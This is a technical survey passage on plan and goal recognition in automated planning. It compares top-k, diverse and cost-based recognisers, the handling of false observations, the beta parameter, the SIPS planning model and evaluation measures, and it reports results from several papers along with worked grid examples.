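Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible meals. They compared it with a simplified version that uses only plan costs, and with Höller and colleagues' 2018 hierarchical recogniser, which returns one answer without probabilities. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's first choice was correct after the agent had completed a given part of its plan. In the table's lower half, the observer missed a fifth of the actions.

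| Observations | Method | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete so far | Three-stage | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| | Costs only | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.3 |
| | Höller and colleagues | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| One fifth missing | Three-stage | 4.9 | 21.8 | 59.5 | 66.0 |
| | Costs only | 3.9 | 29.3 | 75.3 | 86.2 |
| | Höller and colleagues | 4.0 | 22.0 | 73.0 | 86.0 |

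The three-stage model did better early on when nothing was missing, and clearly worse later. Zhang and colleagues explain that the test plans came from planners that minimise cost, so the cost-based version described these agents better. The results therefore show how much worse a recogniser can do with the wrong assumption about the agent's choices, but not which assumption would suit a human cook.

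The paper also reports large gains over the 2018 recogniser when the true meal only has to be among the top three, but that recogniser gives only one answer. Early accuracy was also limited because, to save time, the framework ranked only the first five candidate meals for which the planner found a matching plan. After 20 per cent of the plan, the true meal was among those five only 22.3 per cent of the time, so the framework could not have ranked it first more often with any likelihood. The framework averaged 23.9 seconds per problem, compared with 5.1 for the 2018 recogniser.

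In a second domain, Monroe, the top three goals included the true one 65 per cent of the time after a tenth of the plan, whereas the 2018 recogniser was right 30 per cent of the time. Both reached 100 per cent after three tenths. The comparison excludes problems that took the 2018 recogniser more than 500 seconds.

The framework can in theory handle actions unrelated to the goal, such as picking up a plate while making soup. The agent can insert extra actions into its plan and, in the second stage, choose among them and the necessary ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that each additional unexplained action then lowers a goal's likelihood without reducing it to zero, provided that a planner can find plans with inserted actions whenever they exist. The model has no separate probability for how often people take irrelevant actions, so how much each one lowers the likelihood depends mostly on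 how many other actions were available at the time.

They had no planner that could insert actions, so they could only demonstrate the problem with the 2018 method. When they added milk to a second pan in a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara, the method inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they put spaghetti in a third pan instead, it found no explanation.

### Weighing a sample of plans

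A recogniser that cannot count every plan can use a sample. Rosa and colleagues define the likelihood in this way in their 2026 work on guiding a planner's search:

P(O | G) = total weight of the sampled plans that begin with O / total weight of all the sampled plans.

The observations here are the agent's first actions, with no gaps, but the formula would work equally well with the looser definition of a match. The weights can represent any assumption about how the agent chooses. If every plan has the same weight, the likelihood is a ratio of plan counts. Rosa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all the actions it can perform, including those that lead away from the goal. A plan's weight is then the product, over its steps, of 1/(number of actions available at that step).

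These weights give yet another answer on the small grid. Suppose the sample consists of all the optimal plans and the agent has gone up twice. A corner cell has only two exits and the centre has four, so routes through the corner get more weight. Switching from equal weights to these raises the likelihood from 1/6 to 1/4 for A and from 1/3 to 1/2 for C, which lowers B's posterior from 0.67 to 0.57.

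In practice, Rosa and colleagues sample 100 relaxed plans, in which actions never make anything false, instead of real plans. They use these to estimate how likely each fact is to become true on the way to the goal, then multiply the probabilities for the facts observed so far, as if the facts were independent. Using the result to break ties raised the number of problems a planner solved from 1,510 to 1,560 out of 1,831. The choice of weights made little difference in a stronger planner, which solved 1,621 problems with equal weights and 1,616 with the step-by-step weights. These tests measured how well the likelihood guides a search. A planner can recover from a poor estimate by searching longer, but an observer with only a few sightings of the agent can't.

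## Once the goal is known, which of its plans is the agent following?

The observed moves (0,0)→(0,1) and (1,2)→(2,2) on the small grid show that the agent must be heading for A. It could be going through the corner (up-up-right-right) or the centre (up-right-up-right). Both plans cost 4, so we can't tell which one the agent is following by comparing costs.

Assumptions about how the agent chooses help only a little. If every optimal plan is equally likely, each of the two plans has probability 1/2. If the agent picks at random among the optimal moves at each step, the corner route has probability 2/3, because an agent in the corner has only one optimal move and an agent in the centre has two.

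The two routes share their first and last moves but differ in the two middle moves, so one more observation identifies the plan if it shows either of those two moves.

### Plans that differ only in order

Alice's two plans for ground coffee contain the same actions, so an observer who sees only one action cannot tell which plan she is following. The observer has to see the order in which she takes the mug and grinds the beans, or see the state of the kitchen between the two actions.

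When a recipe has more steps, missing even a few of them leaves the observer with many possible plans. Suppose a recipe has n steps that can come in any order, and the observer sees all but j of them. The missed steps could have come anywhere, so n!/(n−j)! plans still match. For ten steps, that is 10 plans if the observer missed one step, 90 if two and 30,240 if five.

*Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2020) gives an example in which trucks and a plane deliver four packages. The problem has 6,602,112 optimal plans of 20 actions each, but these use only two sets of actions, one for each of two interchangeable trucks. Seeing the truck in use once would identify the set but leave more than three million possible orders of its actions.

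Their tests suggest that this is common. They compared two ways of finding all the optimal plans for standard planning problems, and both succeeded on 280 of them. In 115 of these, the goal had several optimal plans that were all reorderings of one another, in one case 60,480 of them. An observer who knows the goal of an optimal agent in such a problem knows every action in its plan, but not their order. Knowing the actions can be enough, for instance for someone who restocks a kitchen after the cook has left.

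### Records with false and missing observations

*Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* was the first work in this line to infer plans as well as goals. Its method also allows for unreliable records, which may result from a faulty sensor, from malware that covers its tracks or from an agent's mistakes. Two definitions describe how a record can disagree with a particular plan:

- An observation is *false* if none of the plan's actions makes the observed fact true.
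- An observation is *missing* if the plan makes an observable fact true and that fact is not in the record.

An observation can therefore be false relative to one plan and true relative to another. Each plan π gets a combined cost,

V(π) = cost(π) + b₁M(π) + b₂N(π),

where M is the number of missing observations and N the number of false ones. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea set b₁ to 2 and b₂ to 4, so a false observation counts for more than a missing one. Other values gave similar results.

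In one grid example, the agent is heading for A, but Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula gives A a probability of 0.35 and B 0.65 because the observations fit an optimal plan for B. However, an agent heading for B would have made many moves that nobody recorded, while the plan for A leaves only two unrecorded. The combined cost takes unrecorded moves into account, so it favours A.

An ordinary planner can minimise V once the domain includes the penalties. The method changes the domain in four ways:

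- Each observation gets an *explain* action, which costs nothing and requires the observed fact to be true.
- Each observation also gets a *discard* action, which costs b₂ and requires the fact to be false.
- Each original action costs an extra b₁ for every observable fact it makes true that is not in the record.
- Each candidate goal gets a free action that requires the goal to hold and makes a new fluent, "done", true.

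The planner must explain or discard the observations in order and make "done" true. One planning problem covers all the candidate goals, whereas the 2010 method needs two problems for each goal. As published, the definition lets the agent keep acting after "done" becomes true, so a route to A that passes through B could also count as a plan for B. The calculations below assume the plan ends at its goal.

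Suppose every move on the small grid is observable, and the record contains the usual two. These are the seven plans with the lowest combined cost:

| Goal | Plan | Cost | Missing | False | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up-up-right-right | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A | up-right-up-right | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B | up-up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| C | up-up-right | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| C | up-right-up | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
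| C | up-up-right-right-left | 5 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| C | up-right-up-right-left | 5 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The direct route to B doesn't account for the second observation, but it has the same total cost as each of A's two matching plans. Those plans take two more moves than the route to B. One of those moves was observed and costs 1, and the other was not and costs 3. Together they cost 4, the same as discarding an observation.

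The penalty for missing observations therefore suits an observer whose sensors rarely miss anything. An observer who knows that nobody was watching the middle of the route can declare the moves there unobservable. The combined cost is then 4 for A's two plans and 6 for B's.

### From combined costs to probabilities

There are usually too many plans to consider them all, so the method works with a sample. *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* gives each sampled plan the weight

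w(π) = 1 − β′V(π) / ΣV(π′),

where the sum runs over the whole sample and β′ is a constant. If β′ is 1, the weight is one minus the plan's share of the total combined cost. With equal priors, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the plan's probability. A goal's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its sampled plans. If the sample has four plans with equal combined costs, each has a share of 1/4, a weight of 3/4 and a probability of 1/4.

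The formula behaves oddly with the 1,000 plans that the experiments used. A plan of average combined cost has a weight of 0.999, and a plan that costs twice as much has a weight of 0.998. In general, the weights of n plans add up to n − 1 when β′ is 1. A goal with n_G plans in the sample and a share s of the total combined cost therefore has probability

P(G | O) = (n_G − s) / (n − 1).

Since s is between 0 and 1, a goal with 600 of the 1,000 plans has a probability between 0.5996 and 0.6006, whatever those plans cost. The goal's probability is therefore almost equal to its share of the sample. This follows from the formula, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

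Costs then matter mainly because they determine which plans enter the sample, so the answer depends on the sample's size. The table shows the results on the grid for a sample of the three lowest-cost plans above and for a sample of all seven. The last row uses exponential weights, exp(−V), for comparison.

| Sample and weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plans, published weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
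| Seven plans, published weights | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Seven plans, exponential weights | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

None of C's plans is among the best three, but C leads in the larger sample because it has four plans at the next-lowest cost. Exponential weights largely prevent this.

The formula also limits what the observer can learn about a single plan. In a sample of 1,000 plans, none can have a probability above 1/999, however well it fits. The observer can still rank the plans and estimate how likely the agent's plan is to contain a certain action. This estimate is close to the proportion of sampled plans that contain the action, much like the shares from counting optimal plans.

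A larger β′ would increase the contrast. With 1,000 plans and β′ = 500, a plan of average combined cost has a weight of 0.5 and a plan that costs twice as much has a weight of 0. Plans that cost even more get negative weights, which cannot be probabilities.

*Plan Recognition as Probabilistic Trace Alignment*, by Ko, Maggi and colleagues, ranks plans by multiplying each plan's similarity score by its estimated probability given the record. The similarity score falls exponentially with the number of actions one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the record into the plan. The probability can take account of how often people have followed the plan in the past. However, the paper's accuracy tests check only whether the method finds the right goal.

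### Finding the cheapest plans

The most direct way to get a sample is *top-k planning*, which finds the k best plans instead of one. If k is large enough, the sample contains all the optimal plans and some of the next best. Planners do this in three main ways.

The first is K*, an algorithm that extends A* search. As Katz and Lee explain in *K∗ Search over Orbit Space for Top-k Planning*, A* explores part of the problem and records one best route to each state it reaches. Any other step between two explored states is a *sidetrack*. If g(u) is the cost of the best known route to state u, a sidetrack from u to v adds

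g(u) + cost of the step − g(v)

to the cost of a plan. Suppose the recorded route to the centre of the small grid comes through (0,1). Entering the centre from (1,0) is then a sidetrack that adds 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so a plan that uses it can still be optimal. Going back from (0,1) to the start adds 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A second algorithm, Eppstein's, combines sidetracks in order of total added cost to produce the plans one by one, and A* resumes whenever it needs to explore more states.

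The second way is to forbid each plan after finding it. Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning*, run an optimal planner, rewrite the problem to exclude the plan it found, and run the planner again. The rewritten problem has extra fluents that record whether the agent has followed the forbidden plan so far, and its goal requires the agent to have departed from that plan. To save time, the program also derives new plans from each plan it finds by reordering actions and swapping interchangeable objects, such as a robot's left and right grippers, and then forbids the whole group at once.

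The third way is symbolic search, which processes sets of states instead of single states. In *Symbolic Top-k Planning*, Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel (2020) group states by the cost of reaching them. When a group contains a goal state, their planner, SymK, works backwards to reconstruct every plan that leads there.

One of their examples shows what the extra plans can look like. A robot has to take a ball from one room to another and can't come back. The best plan is to pick up the ball, move and drop it. The next two plans do the same but add a pointless drop and pick-up, which happens in the first room in one plan and in the second room in the other.

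Zero-cost actions make this worse. In a domain where passengers can enter and leave a lift at no cost, SymK's plans for one problem all had cost 42 but ranged from 14 to 20,012 actions in length. Thousands of plans in which someone steps in and out of a lift would be of very little use to a recogniser that gives every sampled plan nearly the same weight.

Katz and Lee compared the three approaches on 1,827 standard problems, with k = 1,000 and a 30-minute limit. A version of K* that treats interchangeable states as one solved 1,022, symbolic search solved 892, and forbidding solved 652. Forbidding did best only when k was below 5. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* nevertheless calls SymK, a symbolic search planner, the state of the art and uses it to generate plans.

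### Duplicates and diverse samples

Explain and discard actions also create duplicate plans. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea point out that the order of these actions has no meaning, but a top-k planner still lists every possible order before it moves on to higher-cost plans.

On the small grid, if each move makes a fact true and it stays true, the planner can explain the first observation after any of the four moves in up-up-right-right. That route therefore appears four times in the sample, as does A's other matching route. B's route, up-up, appears three times. A sample with all these duplicates gives A a probability of 8/11, or 0.73, instead of 0.67, even though the duplicates provide no evidence about the agent.

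People who use top-k planners for recognition usually request far more plans than they need, then remove reorderings and group similar plans. *Top-Quality Planning* proposes requesting all plans up to a given cost, with only one plan for each collection of actions. Counting reorderings as one plan, the planner built on this idea found all the optimal plans for 398 of 1,797 problems, while a top-k planner with k set to a million did so for 282.

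Another approach is *diverse planning*, in which the user asks for a certain number of plans, each at least a given distance from all the others. One measure of distance is the proportion of actions that two plans do not share. Together, A's two matching routes use six different moves, two of which they share, so their distance is 2/3. This measure ignores the order of actions, so the two orders for ground coffee have a distance of 0. A diverse sample based on it can show the observer different methods, but it can't contain both of those orders.

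Diverse plans can also have high costs. In *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation*, Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues compared the diverse planner LPG-d with a top-k planner, TK*. They grouped TK*'s plans by similarity and kept one from each group. In the three sets of problems they list, LPG-d's plans differed more from one another, but their average cost was 2 to 11 times as high.

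### The 2016 experiments

Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea tested both kinds of sample on more than 1,000 problems from the campus, kitchen, intrusion detection and IPC-grid domains. Some of the hidden plans were optimal and others were suboptimal. The observer received 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the observations, either unaltered or with two random false observations added, which made up about 12 per cent of the record on average.

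TK* sampled the 1,000 lowest-cost plans, and LPG-d sampled 50 plans at least 0.5 apart. The third method was Ramírez and Geffner's (2010), used with an optimal planner. Each method had 30 minutes per problem.

The paper's main measure is *coverage*, the percentage of problems in which the true goal ranked first or had a probability above 0.05. The table also gives the percentage in which it ranked first, including ties. All figures are averages over the four domains and four sampling rates.

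| Method | Coverage, no false observations | Coverage, two false observations | Ranked first, no false observations | Ranked first, two false observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-d (diverse) | 86 | 79 | 56 | 49 |
| TK* (top-k) | 75 | 46 | 72 | 39 |
| 2010 method | 82 | 35 | 75 | 32 |

LPG-d's coverage barely fell when the record contained false observations, but this is partly because it returns more goals. In a sample of 50 plans with nearly equal weights, a goal needs only about three plans to exceed 0.05. The campus domain has two candidate goals, and LPG-d returned 1.8 on average, which makes high coverage easy. When all the observations were true, LPG-d ranked the true goal first less often than either of the other methods. With false observations, it did best on both measures.

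The 2010 method cannot discard observations, so a false one can leave every goal without a plausible matching plan. In IPC-grid, when the observer had at least three quarters of the true observations and two false ones, all five goals tied with a probability of about zero, which the paper counts as a failure to find the true goal. But in campus, the 2010 method ranked the true goal first in 81 to 100 per cent of problems despite the false observations, compared with 53 to 58 per cent for LPG-d.

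TK* did worst in intrusion detection. With the complete record, it found the true goal in only 2 per cent of problems, mainly because it ran out of time. Faster top-k planners have appeared since, so its results probably understate how well this kind of sample can work.

Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea tested plan recognition by taking a random subset of the actions in the hidden plan and checking whether each method recognised that subset. They considered identifying the whole plan too hard, because the actions in these domains often have no particular order and so combine into a very large number of plans. They left out the 2010 method, which infers only goals.

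TK* found the subset with high probability in 43 per cent of cases and LPG-d in 25 per cent. Each method found it with some probability in only about half the cases. The average probability was 0.48 for TK* and 0.41 for LPG-d. The paper suggests that TK* did better because it looks for low-cost plans, while LPG-d looks for plans that differ from one another.

It is hard to say how much of this success goes beyond recognising the goal. If Alice wants ground coffee, every plan includes brewing, so a method that has found the goal gets that action right without any more information about her plan. The paper doesn't give the size of the subsets, or how many of their actions the observer had already seen. A stricter test would use only unseen actions that appear in some but not all of the goal's optimal plans. On the small grid, after the two observed moves, those are the four moves in the middle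 of the two routes to A.

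## What if the agent does not follow an optimal plan?

Suppose an agent on the small grid is heading for D, in the bottom right corner, but its first move is up. It may have made a mistake or not looked far enough ahead. It may have costs the observer doesn't know about, such as a wet floor at (1,0). Or it may want the observer to think it is going to B. Masters and Sardina (2019) name the same three causes of behaviour that looks irrational in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*.

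The cost-difference formula gives the same result whatever the reason for the move. With β = 1 and equal priors, D's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.06. But the reason affects how long the observer stays wrong. After a mistake, the agent's later moves usually correct the ranking, as they did in the Noisy Walk.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's true costs is misled on every trip, and only a better cost model can fix this, not more observations of the same kind. If stepping onto (1,0) costs 4 instead of 1, the direct route to D costs 5 and the route through the centre costs 4, so going up is optimal. An observer who knows this gives D a probability of 0.20 after the first move.

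A deceptive agent picks moves that the formula will match to the wrong plan. It can keep doing so as long as it is willing to follow a less efficient plan.

Often the observer can't tell whether an action is wasteful. In Masters and Sardina's example, a cook may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort for two of these goals, but it makes sense if the cook is boiling potatoes. Heating the oven is no use for any of the three. Masters and Sardina therefore call one record *strictly less rational* than another only if matching it costs more for every candidate goal.

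### How much should a wasted step count?

The constant β in the likelihood formula sets how heavily extra cost counts against a goal. The table shows its effect for a goal whose cost difference is +2 and for the four goals on the grid after the first move up.

| β | Likelihood if Δ = +2 | Posterior of B | Posterior of A and of C | Posterior of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
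| 1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Each extra unit of cost divides the odds of a matching plan by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 7.4 at β = 2. No single β is right for every domain, because β multiplies a cost and so depends on the units. An observer who switches from minutes to seconds has to divide β by 60 to get the same answers.

Ramírez and Geffner leave the choice of β to whoever builds the recogniser. According to Masters and Sardina, Ramírez's thesis and the published code use β = 1, and the papers mostly don't discuss the value. An observer with records of past trips whose goals are known could instead choose the β that makes those records most probable.

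β can change the order of the goals only if their priors are unequal. Suppose D was five times as likely as B before the agent moved. After the move up, D is still ahead of B at β = 0.5, but behind it at β = 1.

The wrong β also gives the wrong degree of confidence. Masters and Sardina show this with an agent that zigzags across an 11-by-11 grid with three goals. The table gives the most likely goal and its probability at five points along the agent's path. The last column uses their proposed remedy, a β that adjusts itself.

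| Point | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | Self-adjusting β |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | goal 1: 0.97 | goal 1: 0.42 | goal 1: 0.98 |
| w | goal 3: 0.98 | goal 3: 0.44 | goal 3: 0.63 |
| x | goal 2: 0.61 | goal 2: 0.36 | goal 2: 0.39 |
| y | goal 1: 0.995 | goal 1: 0.49 | goal 1: 0.60 |
| z | goal 3: 0.61 | goal 3: 0.37 | goal 3: 0.36 |

Suppose a guard goes to a goal as soon as that goal's probability passes 0.5. At β = 1, the guard runs to a different goal at every point. At β = 0.1, the guard never moves, even at v, where the agent has so far followed an optimal route to goal 1.

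### Confidence that grows with waste

Masters and Sardina prove that the 2010 formula gives more confident predictions as an agent's behaviour gets more erratic, if the wasted actions raise every goal's cost difference by the same amount. One would expect confidence to fall instead. In one of their examples, the agent walks to v and then repeatedly loops back to it. At β = 0.1, the probability of goal 1 is 0.42 on the first visit to v, 0.47 on the second and 0.48 on the tenth.

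The logistic curve causes this. For large cost differences it is almost a plain exponential, so adding a constant to every difference divides all the likelihoods by nearly the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to add up to 1. For small differences the curve is flatter, which makes the leading goal's probability lower than an exponential would. Looping moves every goal into the steep part of the curve, so the leading goal's probability rises. Masters and Sardina now attribute the flattened probabilities in their single-location formula to the same effect, having previously attributed them to numerical precision.

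The theorem depends on the condition about equal increases. On the small grid, if the agent goes up, back down and up again, the cost of matching the record rises by 2 for every goal, but B's probability falls from 0.44 to 0.32. This happens because B's optimal plan, up-up, no longer matches the record. The cost of B's best non-matching plan therefore drops from 4 to 2, and B's cost difference rises by 4 instead of 2.

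Their remedy replaces the logistic curve with a plain exponential and ties β to how wasteful the agent has been:

P(G | O) = α exp(−βΔ), where β = RM^γ and RM = max over G of c(G) / c(G,O).

The rationality measure, RM, is 1 if the record fits an optimal plan for at least one goal, and falls towards 0 as matching the record requires a plan further from optimal for every goal. The constant γ controls how quickly confidence drops. With γ = 2, the probability of goal 1 in the looping example falls from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, close to the 0.33 of a random guess. With equal priors, the goals rank in the same order as under the 2010 formula.

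This makes the observer suitably cautious when the agent is drunk, but it does little against a competent deceiver, who can follow an optimal route towards a false goal and keep RM at 1 until the last moment. Someone with unfamiliar costs may look irrational on every trip, even if their behaviour is regular, so the observer never becomes confident. The problem of units also remains, because β, like RM, is never above 1.

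### Ranking goals by extra cost alone

*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* doesn't use β because it doesn't compute probabilities. It estimates each goal's excess cost, c(G,O) − c(G), and returns the goal or goals with the smallest excess. The agent need not be optimal, since a goal with a large excess is still returned if every other goal's excess is at least as large.

The method also has a setting ε for the share of observations that may be false. The linear program can ignore up to that share, and it ignores whichever observations give the goal the lowest cost. In the paper's example, two goals each cost 3 at best. Seven observations come from a wasteful plan for goal 1, and an eighth is false. Matching all eight costs 13 for goal 1 and 11 for goal 2, so the method picks goal 2. With ε = 0.2, the program may ignore one observation. The costs fall to 7 for goal 1 and 9 for goal 2,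 so the method picks goal 1.

The tests also covered suboptimal plans, which came from a search that trades plan quality for speed and were about a third longer than the optimal ones. Some records had random false observations added, equal to a fifth of their length. The table gives the average agreement with a reference set. For suboptimal plans, this set contains every goal for which the observations imply an extra cost, relative to that goal's optimal cost, no greater than the hidden plan's extra cost relative to the true goal's optimal cost.

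| Hidden plans | False observations | Linear program | 2010 method | Landmark counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | 80% | 77% | 70% |
| Suboptimal | none | 77% | 74% | 70% |
| Optimal | added | 68% | 35% | 61% |
| Suboptimal | added | 69% | 34% | 61% |

Suboptimal behaviour had little effect here, while false observations hurt every method. They hurt the 2010 method most, but it still did better than the linear program in the block-stacking domain when the plans were suboptimal and some observations were false. According to the paper's text, the linear program is twice as fast as the 2010 method, but in its tables the linear program is slower, taking 0.63 seconds on average while the 2010 method took between 0.18 and 0.37.

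These results cover only mild suboptimality. Every hidden plan reached its goal, and the search that produced it never had to undo a mistake partway through. But people turn back after mistakes and sometimes fail to reach their goals.

### Modelling how the agent plans

Cost-based methods consider how expensive the agent's plan is and ignore how the agent found it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the search itself. Their agent repeats a short cycle:

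1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops thinking. With their usual settings, the average is 38.
2. It runs a noisy version of A* search from its current state. It usually examines the most promising state next, but sometimes picks a worse one.
3. When the budget runs out, it carries out the partial plan that leads to the state it selected last.
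4. At the end of the partial plan, or if something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and searches again.

An agent that stops searching for a plan too soon can walk into a dead end, but each stretch of its behaviour still points towards something that looked promising for its goal.

The method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a sample of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for it, because the observer can't add up the probabilities of all the partial plans the agent might have made. In the main tests, it started with ten hypotheses per goal. As each observation arrives, SIPS raises the weight of hypotheses whose plans predicted it and lowers the weight of the others. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, SIPS copies those with high weight and drops those with low weight.

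SIPS extends a partial plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so most observations require little new planning. An optional step proposes goals close to the agent's latest state, or new plans from the point where an old plan stopped matching the observations. This can restore a goal that had dropped out of the sample.

The advantage is clearest in a maze where each key opens one door and then disappears. In one example, the agent wants a blue gem behind two doors. It should collect two more keys first, but it uses its only key on the nearest door and gets stuck. SIPS identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent turns towards the door, and still does after the mistake. A cost-based recogniser can't do this, because no plan for the blue gem exists any more. It ends with equal probabilities for all three gems, although it had earlier ruled out the red one. In another failed attempt,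 the cost-based recogniser picks the only gem that the agent can still get.

The method also reacts slowly when an agent turns back. If the agent has walked a long way in the wrong direction, every plan that matches the observations and reaches the true goal is much longer than the optimal plan, even many steps after the agent has corrected its course.

### Accuracy against speed

Over whole test sets, however, the cost-based method was usually more accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a version that, for each goal, extends the observed actions with an optimal plan from the current state and compares the total length with that of an optimal plan from the initial state. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when agents behaved suboptimally, after the observer had seen the first quarter and the first three quarters of the actions. Times are average seconds per step.

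| Domain (goals) | SIPS: ¼ | SIPS: ¾ | SIPS: time | Cost-based: ¼ | Cost-based: ¾ | Cost-based: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 46% | 67% | 2.3 | 33% | 100% | 7.7 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 75% | 70% | 0.9 | 90% | 83% | 3.1 |
| Block words (5) | 80% | 97% | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 38.9 |
| Intrusion detection (20) | 58% | 80% | 26.6 | 100% | 100% | 330 |

The agents in this test planned exactly as SIPS assumes, with the same settings, so the cost-based method had the wrong model of the agent. It still did better than SIPS in most cases. But it was slower, because it has to find an optimal plan for every goal at every step. With optimal agents in intrusion detection, it took 381 seconds to process each new observation, while SIPS took 12.

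Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that most of these domains don't allow irreversible mistakes, so the test doesn't measure what SIPS does best. They add that a method can rank the right goal first and still give it an inaccurate probability. Both points are fair, but these figures give an observer little reason to switch to SIPS if there is time to plan and every mistake in the domain can be undone.

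SIPS also handled plans made by people. Five volunteers produced 30 plans each. After three quarters of the actions, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in block words.

### Do people judge goals by cost?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a pilot study of human judgements. Eight people (five, according to the supplement) watched ten runs through the maze, six of them wasteful or failed, and every six steps rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the probabilities from SIPS and 0.51 with those from a rival method. The rival method assumes that an agent knows how good each action is but chooses with some randomness, so it treats turning back as a series of random mistakes.

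They don't report a correlation for the cost-based method, but they compare its probabilities over time with those of SIPS on four of the harder runs. They describe the cost-based method as overconfident about the wrong gem and slow to recover.

Other evidence favours scoring each goal by the ratio c(G) / c(G,O), as Vered and colleagues do. Masters and Sardina report that this ratio did best of three formulas in a comparison with human performance. With a ratio, two wasted steps lower the score a lot on a short trip and very little on a long one, which seems closer to common sense than a fixed penalty per step. But the ratio has an odd side effect when an agent keeps wasting effort without favouring any goal. It falls most slowly for the goal with the highest c(G), so that goal eventually becomes the most likely one.

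So there is some support for the idea that people count extra cost against a goal, but very little for the exponential formula. People may also use evidence that plan costs don't reflect, such as a long pause before a move. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* mentions work by Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023) on recognising goals with timing information, which all the methods above ignore.

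### Learning what a particular agent does

If the agent's costs differ from the observer's, a better model of planning errors doesn't help much, because someone who always walks through the park, for example, isn't making a mistake. Elhadad and colleagues learn such habits from recorded trips. They also tested this approach on agents that made pointless turns before each action. With six candidate goals and a tenth of the trip visible, the best recogniser trained by imitation had an F₁ score of 0.47, compared with 0.31 for one trained on rewards. With three tenths visible, the scores were 0.84 and 0.57.

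The imitating recognisers had no such advantage when the agents behaved optimally and there were only two goals. With a tenth of the trip visible, the best of them scored 0.73, while the reward-trained recogniser scored 0.80. Imitation also requires new recordings if the environment changes, whereas a planner needs only the new model.

An observer with less data can at least learn which goals the agent tends to choose. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, estimate the priors by counting goals over repeated episodes:

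P(G) = (k + C_G) / (k × number of goals + total count).

C_G is the count for goal G, and the constant k, set to 1 in their tests, keeps every prior above zero. If Alice had coffee on six mornings and juice on one, the priors are 7/9 and 2/9. Their recogniser multiplies each prior by the share of the goal's landmarks the observer has seen.

The tests used ten past episodes per candidate goal. In block words, with a tenth of the plan visible, the recogniser ranked the true word first in 22 per cent of cases without learned priors. With them, this rose to 44 per cent when the agent chose a favourite word half the time, and to 68 per cent when it always chose the same word. But when the observer saw the complete plan, the priors for the agent that varied its choice reduced accuracy from 100 to 66 per cent. Without priors, the recogniser had returned 1.5 words on average, and the priors probably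 broke some of these ties in favour of the wrong word.

The counting rule underestimates goals that are hard to recognise, because it counts an episode only if the recogniser got it right. Checking whether the recogniser was right also requires knowing the true goal, and an observer who knows the true goals could count them directly.

Masters and Vered also point out that papers often don't say whether the priors stay fixed during an episode or change after each observation. The cost-difference formula uses all the observations so far each time it is applied, so an observer who also carries the latest posterior forward as the new prior counts the early observations twice.

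Priors over goals can't capture how the agent reaches its goal, so they would not help with the walk through the park. An agent that knows it is being watched could also deceive the observer by spending some episodes pursuing goals it doesn't want, which would skew the counts behind the priors. Gusmão and colleagues leave this case for future work.

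## How accurate are recognisers when few actions are seen?

An accuracy figure has to be read together with the number of goals returned. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* uses three measures:

- *Accuracy* is the percentage of problems in which the true goal is among the returned goals.
- *Spread*, as before, is the average number of returned goals.
- *Precision* is 1 divided by the number of returned goals if the true goal is among them, and 0 if it isn't, averaged over all problems.

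Precision is the chance that an observer who picks one of the returned goals at random will be right. With 20 candidate words, a recogniser that returns all of them has an accuracy of 100 per cent and a precision of 5 per cent. One that returns a single random word scores 5 per cent on both. Neither recogniser uses the observations, and their precision is the same even though their accuracy differs.

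Papers don't always calculate these measures in the same way. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) reports *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of all returned goals that are correct. If a recogniser returns only the true goal in one problem, and the true goal with nine others in the next, its precision is 55 per cent, the average of 100 and 10. Its PPV is 18 per cent, because only 2 of the 11 goals it returned across both problems are correct.

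"Accuracy" can also mean the percentage of candidates that the recogniser correctly labels as true or false. This measure is always high when there are many candidates. If one of 20 words is correct and the recogniser returns a different one, it mislabels only those two words and scores 90 per cent.

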